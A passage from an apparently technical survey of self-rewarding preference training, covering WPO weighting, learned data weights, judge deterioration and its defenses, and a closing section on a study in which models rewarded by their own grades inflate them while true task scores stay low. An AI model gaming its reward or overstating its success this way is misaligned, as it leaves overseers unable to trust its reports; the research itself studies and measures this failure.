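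The weights also vary for reasons unrelated to where an answer came from. When ten next words are equally plausible, each has a probability of 0.1, so even an answer that the policy has just written can get a low weight. Zhou and colleagues correct for this with a method they call sampled alignment, which divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy, $\sum_v \pi(v)^2$. With ten equally likely words, that average is also 0.1, so the ratio is 1. After the correction, the policy's own answers have weights close to 1 whether the prompt allows many answers or only a few.

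They trained two models on UltraFeedback and repeated every run with five random seeds. Using WPO instead of DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral-7B model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gains were substantial for 2024, though much stronger models have since made the absolute scores obsolete. On Mistral, WPO reached only 22.0% without the alignment correction, so more than half of the gain depended on it. An alternative correction, which divides by the probability of the most likely token, gave 23.0%.

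Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by the probability of only one of its answers. Weighting by the rejected answer alone worked about as well as using both, while weighting by the chosen answer alone did worse than plain DPO in most settings. This suggests that a pair is most useful when it steers the model away from an answer the model would actually write, and that a good answer can be instructive even if the model was unlikely to produce it.

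### Dividing by the source model's probability

WPO multiplies by the policy's probability but does not divide by the probability under the model that produced the data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this adjustment is correct only if that model was equally likely to write every possible answer.

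Suppose the source model gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and another kind 10%, while the current policy gives them 40% and 20% of the time. The policy's ratio is two to one. Weighting the dataset by the policy's probabilities gives a ratio of 16 to 1, because the first kind is both more common in the data and weighted more heavily. The true importance weights, 0.5 and 2, restore the ratio to two to one.

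Ackermann and colleagues apply the full correction to a reward model. Their method is meant to keep it from going stale as the policy changes, without new answers or labels:

1. Label pairs of answers from the starting policy and train a reward model on them.
2. Train the policy against this reward model for 100,000 samples.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs, weighting each by how much more or less likely the current policy is than the starting policy to write its two answers.
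4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and continue training.

A large reward model stood in for human raters. It labelled the training pairs, and it also judged how often the trained policy's answer beat a reference answer:

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | Reward model, uncorrected | Reward model, retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
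| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The corrected method won in every row, but importance weighting may explain only part of the gain. In a separate run on summaries with Pythia 1B, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model reached 67.5%. The weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to keep them stable. A pair that had become a billion times less likely still kept about 98% of its weight.

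Ackermann and colleagues write that WPO consistently improves on DPO despite its flaw, but in their own results WPO beats DPO in three of the six rows and trails in the other three. Only the first row averages several seeds, and there WPO leads by 3.3 points. This was also an unfavourable test for WPO, because the answers came from the model that DPO started from, which left little mismatch to correct.

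WPO still has the practical advantage of not needing the probability of every answer under the model that wrote it, which a true correction requires. Some of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers are closed, so nobody outside the companies that own them can compute those probabilities.

### Why these weights can't repair a wrong label

An importance weight for a labelled pair should in principle include the probability of the label. Ackermann and colleagues include it, but it cancels because the labeller would give the same answers the same label whichever model wrote them. The weight therefore depends only on the two answers, so swapping "chosen" and "rejected" leaves it unchanged.

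A formula from Qu and colleagues shows what follows from this. Let $q$ be the share of labels on similar pairs that favour the first answer. Let $g^+$ be the weight of a pair whose label favours the first answer, and $g^-$ the weight of one whose label favours the second. The loss is then lowest at a margin of

$$m = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}$$

If the two weights are equal, the last term is zero and the policy's target margin is the same as before. For example, the length-biased judge from the previous section picks the better answer only 40% of the time when that answer is shorter. DPO's target margin for those pairs is −0.41, whether each pair has a weight of 0.67 or 0.05. A small weight slows the learning of the wrong preference but doesn't change which answer gets most of the labels. In a network, it can also help indirectly, because pairs with a larger weight have more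 influence on the shared parameters.

Correcting the label requires weights that depend on which answer each label favours. If random flips have lowered a true preference of 0.9 to 0.74, labels that favour the better answer need 3.2 times the weight of those that favour the worse one. This works only if both kinds of label exist. When a judge gives the same wrong verdict on every similar pair, the share of labels favouring a given answer, $q$, is 0 or 1, and no finite ratio of weights changes the target.

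In a self-rewarding loop, WPO could even make wrong labels more influential. Some evidence suggests that judges favour text to which they assign high probability, and WPO gives the most weight to pairs whose answers are probable under the policy. If the judge wrongly prefers a probable answer to another that is nearly as probable, the pair gets close to full weight.

These weights also have little effect when the model has just written the answers itself. The policy and the source are then the same model, so every true importance weight is 1, and WPO's alignment correction is meant to give the same value. The weights spread out from 1 as training changes the policy during the round, but the next round starts with new answers. They matter more in loops that reuse old data, such as DICE, which mixes its new pairs with pairs from UltraFeedback.

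Zhou and colleagues ran one test with mostly on-policy data, collecting five answers per prompt from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo. WPO's lead over DPO was 1.6 points for Llama-3, compared with 5.6 on UltraFeedback. For Mistral it was 4.1, about the same as on UltraFeedback. The GPT-4 Turbo answers were still off-policy, so the test doesn't measure WPO's lead on self-generated data alone.

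### When the model's own answers differ from good human ones

Self-generated data match the policy by construction, but they can still differ from the answers people would want the model to learn from. In *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2024) measured this mismatch in a related kind of self-training, where a model learns to imitate its own solutions without preference pairs.

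Llama-3-8B wrote 15 solutions to each question, and a majority vote picked the final answer. To compare each remaining solution with a small set of solutions written by people, the researchers divided the model's average loss on the human solutions by its loss on that solution. They inverted any result below 1, so 1 means a perfect match and larger numbers mean a worse one.

On GSM8K, the human solutions had an average loss of 2.06. A generated solution with a loss of 2.0 gets a score of 1.03, while solutions with losses of 1.03 and 4.12 both get a score of 2. The score therefore penalizes solutions that are too predictable to the model as well as those that are too surprising. It is a crude measure, because two very different texts can have the same loss.

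Jiang and colleagues kept the 80% of solutions with the lowest scores and fine-tuned the model on them. This is the average accuracy over six datasets of mathematics, commonsense and logical inference:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 22.1% |
| Majority vote only | 34.0% |
| Majority vote, then the model's own ratings | 38.7% |
| Majority vote, then weighting the loss by mismatch | 34.2% |
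| Majority vote, then filtering by mismatch | 40.4% |
| Majority vote, then an outside reward model | 40.4% |

Filtering by mismatch worked as well as filtering with an outside reward model, but weighting the loss gave almost no improvement. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the roughness of their estimate. The weighted loss also uses the ratio before any inversion, so a solution with half the average human loss gets double weight, even though the filter treats that solution as a poor match.

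Some solutions with correct answers were badly mismatched. Jiang and colleagues describe some that repeated themselves, skipped the reasoning, or reached the right number by faulty logic. A vote on final answers accepts all of these. Correct answers became less common as the mismatch grew, but both correct and incorrect answers appeared at every level of mismatch.

This method needs only a few human solutions as a reference. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed between 36.5% and 37.0% across six different sets of 50 or 100 solutions, because only their average loss enters the formula. But the human solutions don't prevent accuracy from declining over many rounds. When the researchers trained each new model on solutions from the previous one, accuracy still fell, though more slowly than when the model filtered its solutions by its own ratings.

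### Learning the weights

All the weights so far come from a fixed formula. Researchers can also learn them with two nested loops. The inner loop trains the model on the weighted examples. The outer loop scores the resulting model on a separate objective and adjusts the weights to improve that score.

In a single training step, each pair's gradient gives a direction in which training would move the model's parameters. If moving in that direction would also lower the outer loss, the pair's weight goes up, and if it would raise the outer loss, the weight goes down. The weight therefore depends on the pair's effect on the model, so labels that favour different answers can get different weights. This means learned weights may counteract wrong labels, which importance weights cannot do.

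Qu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the nested loops recover exactly the preference that DPO would have learned from clean labels. These conditions include clean labels for the outer objective and some chance that either answer is labeled as preferred in the observed data. The errors the method can correct therefore depend on what the outer objective is based on.

### An anchor of trusted labels

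The most direct anchor is a small target set of carefully labelled pairs. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used such a set to learn how to weight the training data for reward models. Their training data were 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. One of their target sets had 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and programming, labelled by qualified annotators or selected by mathematical correctness.

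The method works backwards through a stretch of training to calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss on the target set. Doing this for the whole run at once takes a lot of computing resources, so the researchers usually split the run into 10 or 20 segments and updated the weights after each one.

A reward model trained on unweighted data had a loss of 0.663 on separate test comparisons of the same kind, barely better than the 0.693 from giving every answer the same score. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557, which raised the geometric mean probability that the model assigned to the preferred answer from about 52% to 57%.

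In another experiment, closer to the problem of self-made labels, Gemini 3 Flash judged the same Arena pairs and agreed with the human votes 68% of the time. The researchers trained reward models on 45,000 human labels, 110,000 Gemini labels, or both. Without weights, the human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, and adding the Gemini labels didn't improve it. With learned weights, the loss from the Gemini labels alone was much closer to the loss from the human labels, and the mixture gave the lowest loss. Many imperfect machine labels can therefore be useful when a trusted set is used to decide which of them to use.

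Reserving some trusted pairs to set the weights can work better than training on all of them. For every budget of trusted pairs the researchers tried, test loss was lowest when they used 250 to set the weights and added the rest to the training data.

Driss and colleagues also trained a simple function to predict a weight from numerical representations of the prompt and both answers. They fitted it using a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, then reused it for models with up to 7 billion parameters and on comparisons it had not seen. In both cases the weighted models beat the unweighted ones. A self-rewarding loop produces new pairs in every round, so it would need a function like this instead of a separate weight for each old pair.

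Driss and colleagues did not test a target set labeled by the model itself. Their outer loop treats the target labels as correct. Their objective therefore implies that, with such a set, the loop would raise the weights of pairs that help reproduce the model's verdicts and lower the weights of human votes that contradict them. If the model favored longer answers, the loop would treat correct votes for short answers as noise.

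Even with a trustworthy anchor, reweighting can discard a wrong label but not reverse it, because the weights can't fall below zero. If a self-judge mislabels every pair of some kind, reweighting can at best remove those pairs, and the model can only learn the right preference from other data.

### An anchor of old labels and an outside reward model

*Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses learned weights to divide training between existing pairs and new ones. Its method, MetaAPO, uses a small network that takes as input how well the policy agrees with the label on an existing pair and outputs a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for that pair.

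The weight $w$ determines both how often a prompt gets new answers and how much they count in training. With probability $1-w$, the policy generates eight new answers to the prompt, and an outside reward model picks the best and the worst to form a new pair. Training then gives the old pair a weight of $w$ and the new pair $1-w$. If $w$ is 0.8, the prompt has a 20% chance of getting new answers, and the new pair, if there is one, gets 20% of the weight. Prompts that get no new answers are not used in that iteration.

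For Llama-3.1-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.2% with DPO on old pairs, 40.0% with DPO on only new pairs, and 43.2% with MetaAPO, which needed new answers for only 58% of the prompts. Replacing the learned weights in MetaAPO's loss with equal ones lowered its win rate to 37.7%, and replacing the small network with a fixed formula lowered it to 40.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, MetaAPO beat DPO on new pairs by only one point.

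MetaAPO has no separate trusted set. Its outer objective is the same weighted loss on recent training batches, with the policy held fixed. Let $\ell_{\text{old}}$ and $\ell_{\text{new}}$ be $\log \sigma(m)$ for the old and new pairs. The objective raises $w$ when $\ell_{\text{old}}$ is larger and lowers it when $\ell_{\text{new}}$ is larger, so the weight shifts towards whichever label the policy already fits better. Yang and colleagues describe the difference between $\ell_{\text{old}}$ and $\ell_{\text{new}}$ as the potential gain from new data, but a policy can fit a wrong label easily. The method therefore relies on the sources of its labels for correctness. GPT-4 labelled the old pairs, and a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels labelled the new ones.

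If the policy labelled the new pairs by its own implicit reward, their margins would never be negative, so $\ell_{\text{new}}$ would never fall below $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. An old pair whose label contradicts the policy has a negative margin, so its $\ell_{\text{old}}$ is always below −0.69. The network would therefore learn to shift weight from old labels to the policy's own for prompts where the old labels could have corrected the policy. It would also generate more self-labelled pairs for those prompts.

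### An anchor of the model's own verdicts

Qu and colleagues remove outside labels from the outer objective. Their method translates a prompt from English into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but should preserve the meaning. If the policy's implicit reward gives one answer at least a 60% chance of being preferred under the original prompt, that preference becomes the target label for the back-translated prompt. The outer loop then adjusts the weights so that the trained model ranks the answers the same way under both wordings.

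A small network sets each training pair's weight using the sum and difference of the two answers' implicit rewards. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data after flipping some labels at random. They also trained a comparison version whose outer objective used 256 or 512 preference pairs that three language models had checked. The win rates are against standard DPO, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Verdicts that changed with the order of the answers count as ties, so a win rate below 50% doesn't mean DPO won more often.

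| Task and share of labels flipped | Mean weight, correct labels | Mean weight, flipped labels | Win rate, own verdicts as anchor | Win rate, checked labels as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 61.6% | 52.8% |
| Summaries, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Summaries, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Dialogue, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| Dialogue, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 74.0% | 73.4% |
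| Dialogue, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 40.6% | 39.0% |

The model's own verdicts worked about as well as the checked labels, and better at the lowest noise level. The network also learned to give flipped labels less weight, though at 40% noise on dialogue it hardly distinguished them from unflipped ones. The outer objective seems to do more than give more weight to labels that match the policy, since a fixed weight of $\sigma(m)$, which does only that, matched the learned weights in one setting and trailed them by 2.5 to 12 points in the other five.

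This success depends on the kind of noise. Most labels were still correct and the errors were random, so the policy could learn the right pattern from the majority and then identify labels that didn't fit it. The policy learned the correct preferences from the training labels, although the outer objective never used them directly. The proof about recovering clean preferences doesn't cover this version, because it requires clean labels in the outer objective.

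Qu and colleagues also checked how often the policy's confident verdicts were right, using a policy trained on data with no added flips. On the dialogue data, 24.4% of the verdicts disagreed with the original labels, but only 2.8% changed after translation, so at least 21.6% were both wrong and stable. The same calculation gives at least 11.4% for summaries. Rewording a prompt can expose a verdict that depends on the wording, but a model that prefers the longer answer will usually prefer it under either wording.

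If the policy also supplied the training labels through the same implicit reward, every label would match the policy's preference at the start of training, so no pair would have a negative margin. The network relies mainly on negative margins to identify flipped labels. A mislabeled pair and a correctly labeled pair could then have the same margin and sum of rewards, and the network would have to give them the same weight.

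## How the judge deteriorates as the model trains

Reweighting can make a bad label count for less, but the judge that produced it keeps changing. In a self-rewarding loop, the same parameters write the answers and grade them, so a mistake in one round can make the judge worse at labeling the next. This feedback could explain why some loops get steadily worse, as Llama-2 did under plain self-rewarding. To test this, Zhu and colleagues measured the judge on the model's current answers and separated the harm caused by bad labels from the harm caused by a changing judge.

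### Measuring self-reward fidelity

Let $o(x,y)$ be a trusted outside reward for an answer and $r(x,y)$ the model's own reward, both between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues define self-reward fidelity as

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\,\big]$$

where the average runs over answers sampled from the current model. If both rewards can only be 0 or 1, $F$ is the share of answers on which they agree.

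Most of the experiments used questions from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The model judged each of its answers "safe" or "unsafe", and an answer to a harmful request counted as safe only if it was a refusal. GPT-5 supplied the trusted verdicts, and "answer quality" here means the share of answers that GPT-5 labeled safe. Each run had three rounds of DPO, with five sampled answers per prompt.

Llama-3.1-8B started with an answer quality of 89.9% and a fidelity of 84.8%. After three ordinary rounds, quality rose to 92.2% and fidelity to 91.1%.

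These fidelity figures depend on how common safe answers are. A judge that called every answer safe would have had a fidelity of 89.9% at the start, higher than the real judge's, even though it could never tell two answers apart. A rise in fidelity can therefore mean that the judge has become more accurate, or only that it has become more lenient while the answers became safer. For the same reason, fidelity figures from different tasks are not directly comparable.

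### Separating bad labels from feedback

To find out how much fidelity the loop needs, Zhu and colleagues kept the model and the training recipe fixed and changed only the labels. They flipped a random share of the verdicts that agreed with GPT-5's. Flipping 5% lowered the initial fidelity from 84.8% to 80.6%, and flipping 15% lowered it to 72.1%. Over three rounds, answer quality rose 0.3 points at 80.6% fidelity, but fell 6.1 points at 76.3% and 13.3 points at 72.1%. When the researchers corrected wrong verdicts instead, answer quality rose to as much as 95.6%.

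Bad labels would hurt any preference training, so this result alone doesn't show that the judge deteriorated. The researchers therefore ran a second version of each experiment with a frozen judge. Both versions shared the first round, including its flipped labels. After that, one used its current model as the judge and the other used the original model. Neither had any more flipped labels, and both policies kept training on fresh answers. In this table, the changes are in percentage points of answer quality, and the first-round figures follow from the reported totals:

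| Initial fidelity | First round, shared | Next two rounds, moving judge | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, the bad labels alone lowered the score by only half a point. Almost all the damage came later, and only when the judge had also trained on those labels. This is the best evidence so far that feedback through the judge can turn a small error into a collapse. Answer quality is also a poor early warning, because at 76.3% the model's answers improved in the first round, and someone watching only the answers would have seen no reason to stop.

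The last row differs from the others because most of its labels are reversed (17% fidelity), so DPO teaches the model to give unsafe answers. The frozen judge stopped most of the later decline but did not undo the first round's damage.

The fidelity needed varies with the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8% fidelity, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds without any flipped labels. It improved only when the researchers corrected at least 30% of its wrong verdicts, which brings fidelity to about 80%, close to where Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving. But on ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen-3-4B started at 78.5% fidelity and still improved slightly, from 32.2% to 34.6%.

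Fu and colleagues argue that the influence of a poor starting model fades over repeated rounds. This is compatible with the importance of starting fidelity, because their theory is about how confident the model becomes, not how good its answers are.

An unfavourable selection of training prompts can also make a self-rewarding loop collapse, even one that uses CREAM, without anyone flipping labels by hand.

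A developer could check fidelity after each round by having people or a stronger model label a small sample of answers. Zhu and colleagues tried samples of 32 to 256, and even 32 labels were enough to distinguish a healthy run, at about 91%, from a damaged one, at about 74%. Detecting the start of a decline is harder. In a simple random sample of 256 answers, an estimate near 85% has a standard error of about 2 points, and only 4 points separated a run that improved from one that barely did.

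The experiments have other limits. The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may start with more reliable judgement. The flips were random, whereas a real judge's errors tend to favour the same kinds of answer. GPT-5 is also an imperfect judge, although replacing it with a small safety classifier in one collapsed run changed measured answer quality by at most one point.

### Why training the answers changes the judge

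Zhu and colleagues explain the feedback by comparing two gradients. Let $L_J$ be a loss that is low when the model gives correct verdicts, and $g_J$ its gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient from training on answers. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g$, which changes the judge's loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle g_J, g\rangle$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient of the judge's loss is $g_J = (2, 1)$. If good labels give a training gradient of $g = (1, 1)$, the inner product is 3, and a step of 0.01 lowers the judge's loss by about 0.03, even though nobody trained the model to judge. If bad labels change the training gradient to $g = (-1, 1)$, the inner product is −1, and the same step raises the judge's loss by about 0.01.

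Both effects provably occur whenever the step is small enough. The proof covers one step on a fixed batch of answers. It doesn't establish that low fidelity turns the gradient against the judge, or that the harm accumulates over many rounds. But the measurements fit the explanation. With trusted labels, the two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction across most of the network, while in a run that was collapsing, they pointed in opposite directions in many parts of it.

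Sharing parameters between tasks can make a model drift further from its starting point, even when the reward is sound. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a small model to write programs, with unit tests supplying the reward. In one run, the model only wrote programs. In another, it also practised comparing programs and repairing faulty ones, and all three tasks updated the same small set of weights. After five rounds, the second model's KL divergence from the starting model was 34 times as large as the first's, even though the second run penalised that divergence more strongly.

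On a separate programming benchmark, the second model solved 77.1% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 79.6% for the first. The difference is about four problems out of 164, and each run used a single random seed, so it is uncertain whether the extra drift, though clear, hurt performance. The second model also had more training in total, which means sharing the weights may not be the only cause.

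A changing judge doesn't always get much worse. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a run in which the researchers replaced the original judge with the current checkpoint. The average test score fell only from 5.44 to 5.26 out of 8, and the judge was not the main cause when the run later collapsed. The paper still recommends checking the judge each time it changes, because a worse judge can otherwise look the same as a worse policy.

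### Protecting the verdicts

If answer training harms the judge through particular directions in the parameters, one remedy is to change the parameters less in those directions. Zhu and colleagues call their version Projection Decoupling Defense. It starts with 16 probes, each a question paired with the initial model's answer. For each probe, it computes a verdict score, the log-probability of "safe" minus that of "unsafe". The gradient of this score shows which parameter changes would affect the verdict.

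At the start of each round, the method finds the set of directions spanned by the 16 gradients. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions, and let $\Delta$ be the update that the optimiser proposes. The method applies

$$\Delta' = \Delta - \alpha\, Q Q^{\top} \Delta$$

instead. The product $QQ^{\top}\Delta$ is the part of the update that would change the probes' verdicts, and $\alpha$ is the share of it to remove. Suppose there were one probe, whose verdict depended only on the first of two parameters. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the researchers' default, a proposed update of (4, 3) would become (2, 3). The verdict would change by half as much, and the second parameter would train as usual.

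The probes need no trusted labels. The method keeps the verdicts from changing quickly, whether or not they are right.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the model that collapsed in ordinary training, the projection raised final answer quality from 45.4% to 84.4%. This was still below its starting quality of 88.6%, so the model would have done better without self-rewarding. For the three models that were already stable, the projection lowered final quality by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

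Freezing the judge is a simpler alternative. The next table compares the two on Llama-3.1-8B after three rounds, with ordinary prompts and with an unfavourable selection:

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Unfavourable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Moving judge | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Moving judge with projection | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Frozen judge | 91.5% | 87.7% |

With unfavourable prompts, the frozen judge did better than the projection on this model but worse on Qwen-2.5-7B, where it scored 79.4% against the projection's 81.7%. Neither method is reliably better, and no method in these tests restored the model's original performance. The choice of which directions to remove seems to matter, since on Llama-3.1-8B, removing random directions, or only matching the size of the projection's updates, left answer quality more than 5 points below the projection's.

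The projection added only 2.4% to the time per round and 4.2 GB to a peak GPU memory of 66.1 GB. Its greater drawback is that it removes useful learning along with harmful learning. Zhu and colleagues used trusted labels to sort what it had removed from Llama-3.1-8B's updates in the third round. With ordinary prompts, 45% of the removed part (by squared size) would have made the judge more accurate and 40% would have made it less accurate, with the rest unclear. With unfavourable prompts, 15% would have made it more accurate and 76% less accurate. The method can't keep the useful part without labels that identify it.

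The probes also need to resemble the task. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on unfavourable prompts from the safety data, safety probes raised its final answer quality by 10.7 points. The same probes added only about 3 points on ARC and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

Both remedies keep the judge near its starting point, which could limit longer training runs. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy can learn only the distinctions its judge can make, so a frozen judge eventually stops being useful. In their system, a "challenger" model writes difficult tasks, a "solver" model answers them, and a separate judge model scores the answers and is trained between rounds.

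J-Zero's judge never learns from its own scores. Its training labels come from how the answers arose:

- The solver's answer to a task beats the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks beats one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines declined after two. It also did better with a changing judge than with a frozen one. So a judge can change over many rounds without deteriorating, as long as its labels don't come from its own judgments.

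J-Zero's judge is a separate reward model that was trained on a large set of preferences before the loop began, and training the solver doesn't change the judge's parameters. J-Zero therefore doesn't show that a model can safely be its own judge. Its labels also rest on assumptions that can fail. An assembled answer is probably longer as well as more complete, so the judge could learn to prefer length.

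### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

A loop can lose its training signal even if the judge stays the same. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed the chosen and rejected answers of Llama-3.1-8B through four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. GPT-4o-mini scored both, and the gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar. Both answers come from the same model, so the difference between them narrows as its weaker answers improve and its answers become less varied.

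The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair shows why this matters:

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket contains the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely, minus the direction that makes the rejected one more likely. If the two answers are nearly the same, the directions nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket's size is at most $C\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the two answers. Since $C$ can differ from pair to pair, the bound doesn't determine how quickly the signal fades.

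The labels also become less reliable as the answers converge, whereas a fading gradient alone would only stall training. Suppose a judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If one answer is truly 0.9 points better than another, the judge ranks them correctly 90% of the time. If the true gap shrinks to 0.1, it ranks them correctly only 56% of the time. The judge is as good as before, but its labels are close to guesses, and DPO still treats each one as certain. Self-reward fidelity could fail to detect this problem because it compares the rewards for single answers, not the order of two similar ones.

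Wang and colleagues restore the contrast by taking answers from different stages of training. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. Its own best answer becomes "chosen", and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes "rejected".
2. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place. The current model then trains on the improved pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

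Since each round trains two models, the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They also tested a version without the future model. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Method | Rounds | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | – | 5.96% | 8.73% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% |
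| Past model only | 4 | 29.06% | 25.73% |
| Past and future models | 2 | 29.44% | 27.94% |

Most of the gain came from the simpler of the two changes, using old answers as the rejected ones. The advantage varied widely between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.53% to 34.01%. On Llama-3.1-70B, the ordinary win rate rose only from 32.91% to 33.66%, though the length-controlled rate rose by 3 points. For the 3B Llama, the win rate more than doubled while the length-controlled rate stayed at 3.4%, which suggests its answers mostly got longer.

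This last result points to a risk in the method. If the newer model writes longer answers than the original, many pairs will contrast a long new answer with a short old one, and training will push the model toward still longer answers. The method uses the initial model's answers only as rejected ones, so it cannot return to an older answer that was better. The current model still does all the scoring. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if ordinary self-rewarding brought no improvement. In another test, using an outside judge with 13 billion parameters improved both their method and the ordinary loop, so greater contrast did not make up for a weaker judge.

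### When the model's grade is its reward

In the loops described so far, a model gains nothing by giving all its answers higher grades, because DPO uses only the order of the grades. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies the case where the grade itself is the reward, so the model can gain by inflating it. "Wireheading" means interfering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats stimulated the pleasure centres of their own brains.

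In theory, a model that can always award itself full marks earns the most reward by doing so at every step. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ per step, and that future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step. Giving itself full marks forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doing the task honestly once and then giving itself full marks is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, so if honest work earns 0.2, that one honest step lowers the total by at least 0.8. This calculation doesn't establish whether training will lead the model to give itself full marks.

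To see whether it would, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. There were three versions of the training:

- In "Control", the reward was the true score for the task.
- In "Honest", the model also graded its answer, but the reward was still the true score.
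- In "Selfgrade", the model's grade was the reward.

On the summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade version rose quickly to about 0.95, while its true score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control version. Models in the Selfgrade version inflated their own grades on all three tasks, though much less on film reviews, where the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades but still answered 75% of the arithmetic problems correctly, so a model can learn a task while learning to overstate its success.

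Honest used the same grading prompt as Selfgrade but separated the grade from the reward, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the incentive. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the true score by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. On the other two tasks, the Honest models barely inflated their grades or graded themselves too low. Removing the incentive therefore eliminated much but not all of the inflation.

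The remaining 0.55 is hard to interpret because some of this apparent overconfidence may come from comparing two unlike scales. The true score for a summary was ROUGE, which counts the words it shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons between versions, in which Selfgrade had more inflation than Honest and a lower true score than Control.

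Africa and Ting used two small models and an unusually direct path from grade to reward. In their online summary, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, they write that the problem isn't a large concern at present, because developers usually curate self-evaluation data before training on it. They expect it to matter more if models start training continuously without supervision. They also think that two models grading each other would inflate their grades, since each model's reward would still depend on grades the models produce.

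Separating grade from reward also has limited use in a self-rewarding loop. In the Honest version, the reward came from an outside score, and a developer who has such a score for every answer doesn't need the model's own score.

Milder inflation can still do harm when the grade isn't a direct reward. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, for example, grades clustered near the maximum, which made answers harder to rank. The judge also began giving grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions allowed only whole points. Wu and colleagues note that these fractional grades preserved some ability to tell answers apart.

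Some judges give nearly every answer the same grade from the start. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a prompted Qwen2.5-7B gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples from a model in training. If full marks occurred independently at that rate, all the answers would get full marks in 69% of groups of eight. Reinforcement learning that compares answers within a group would learn nothing from the judge in those groups.

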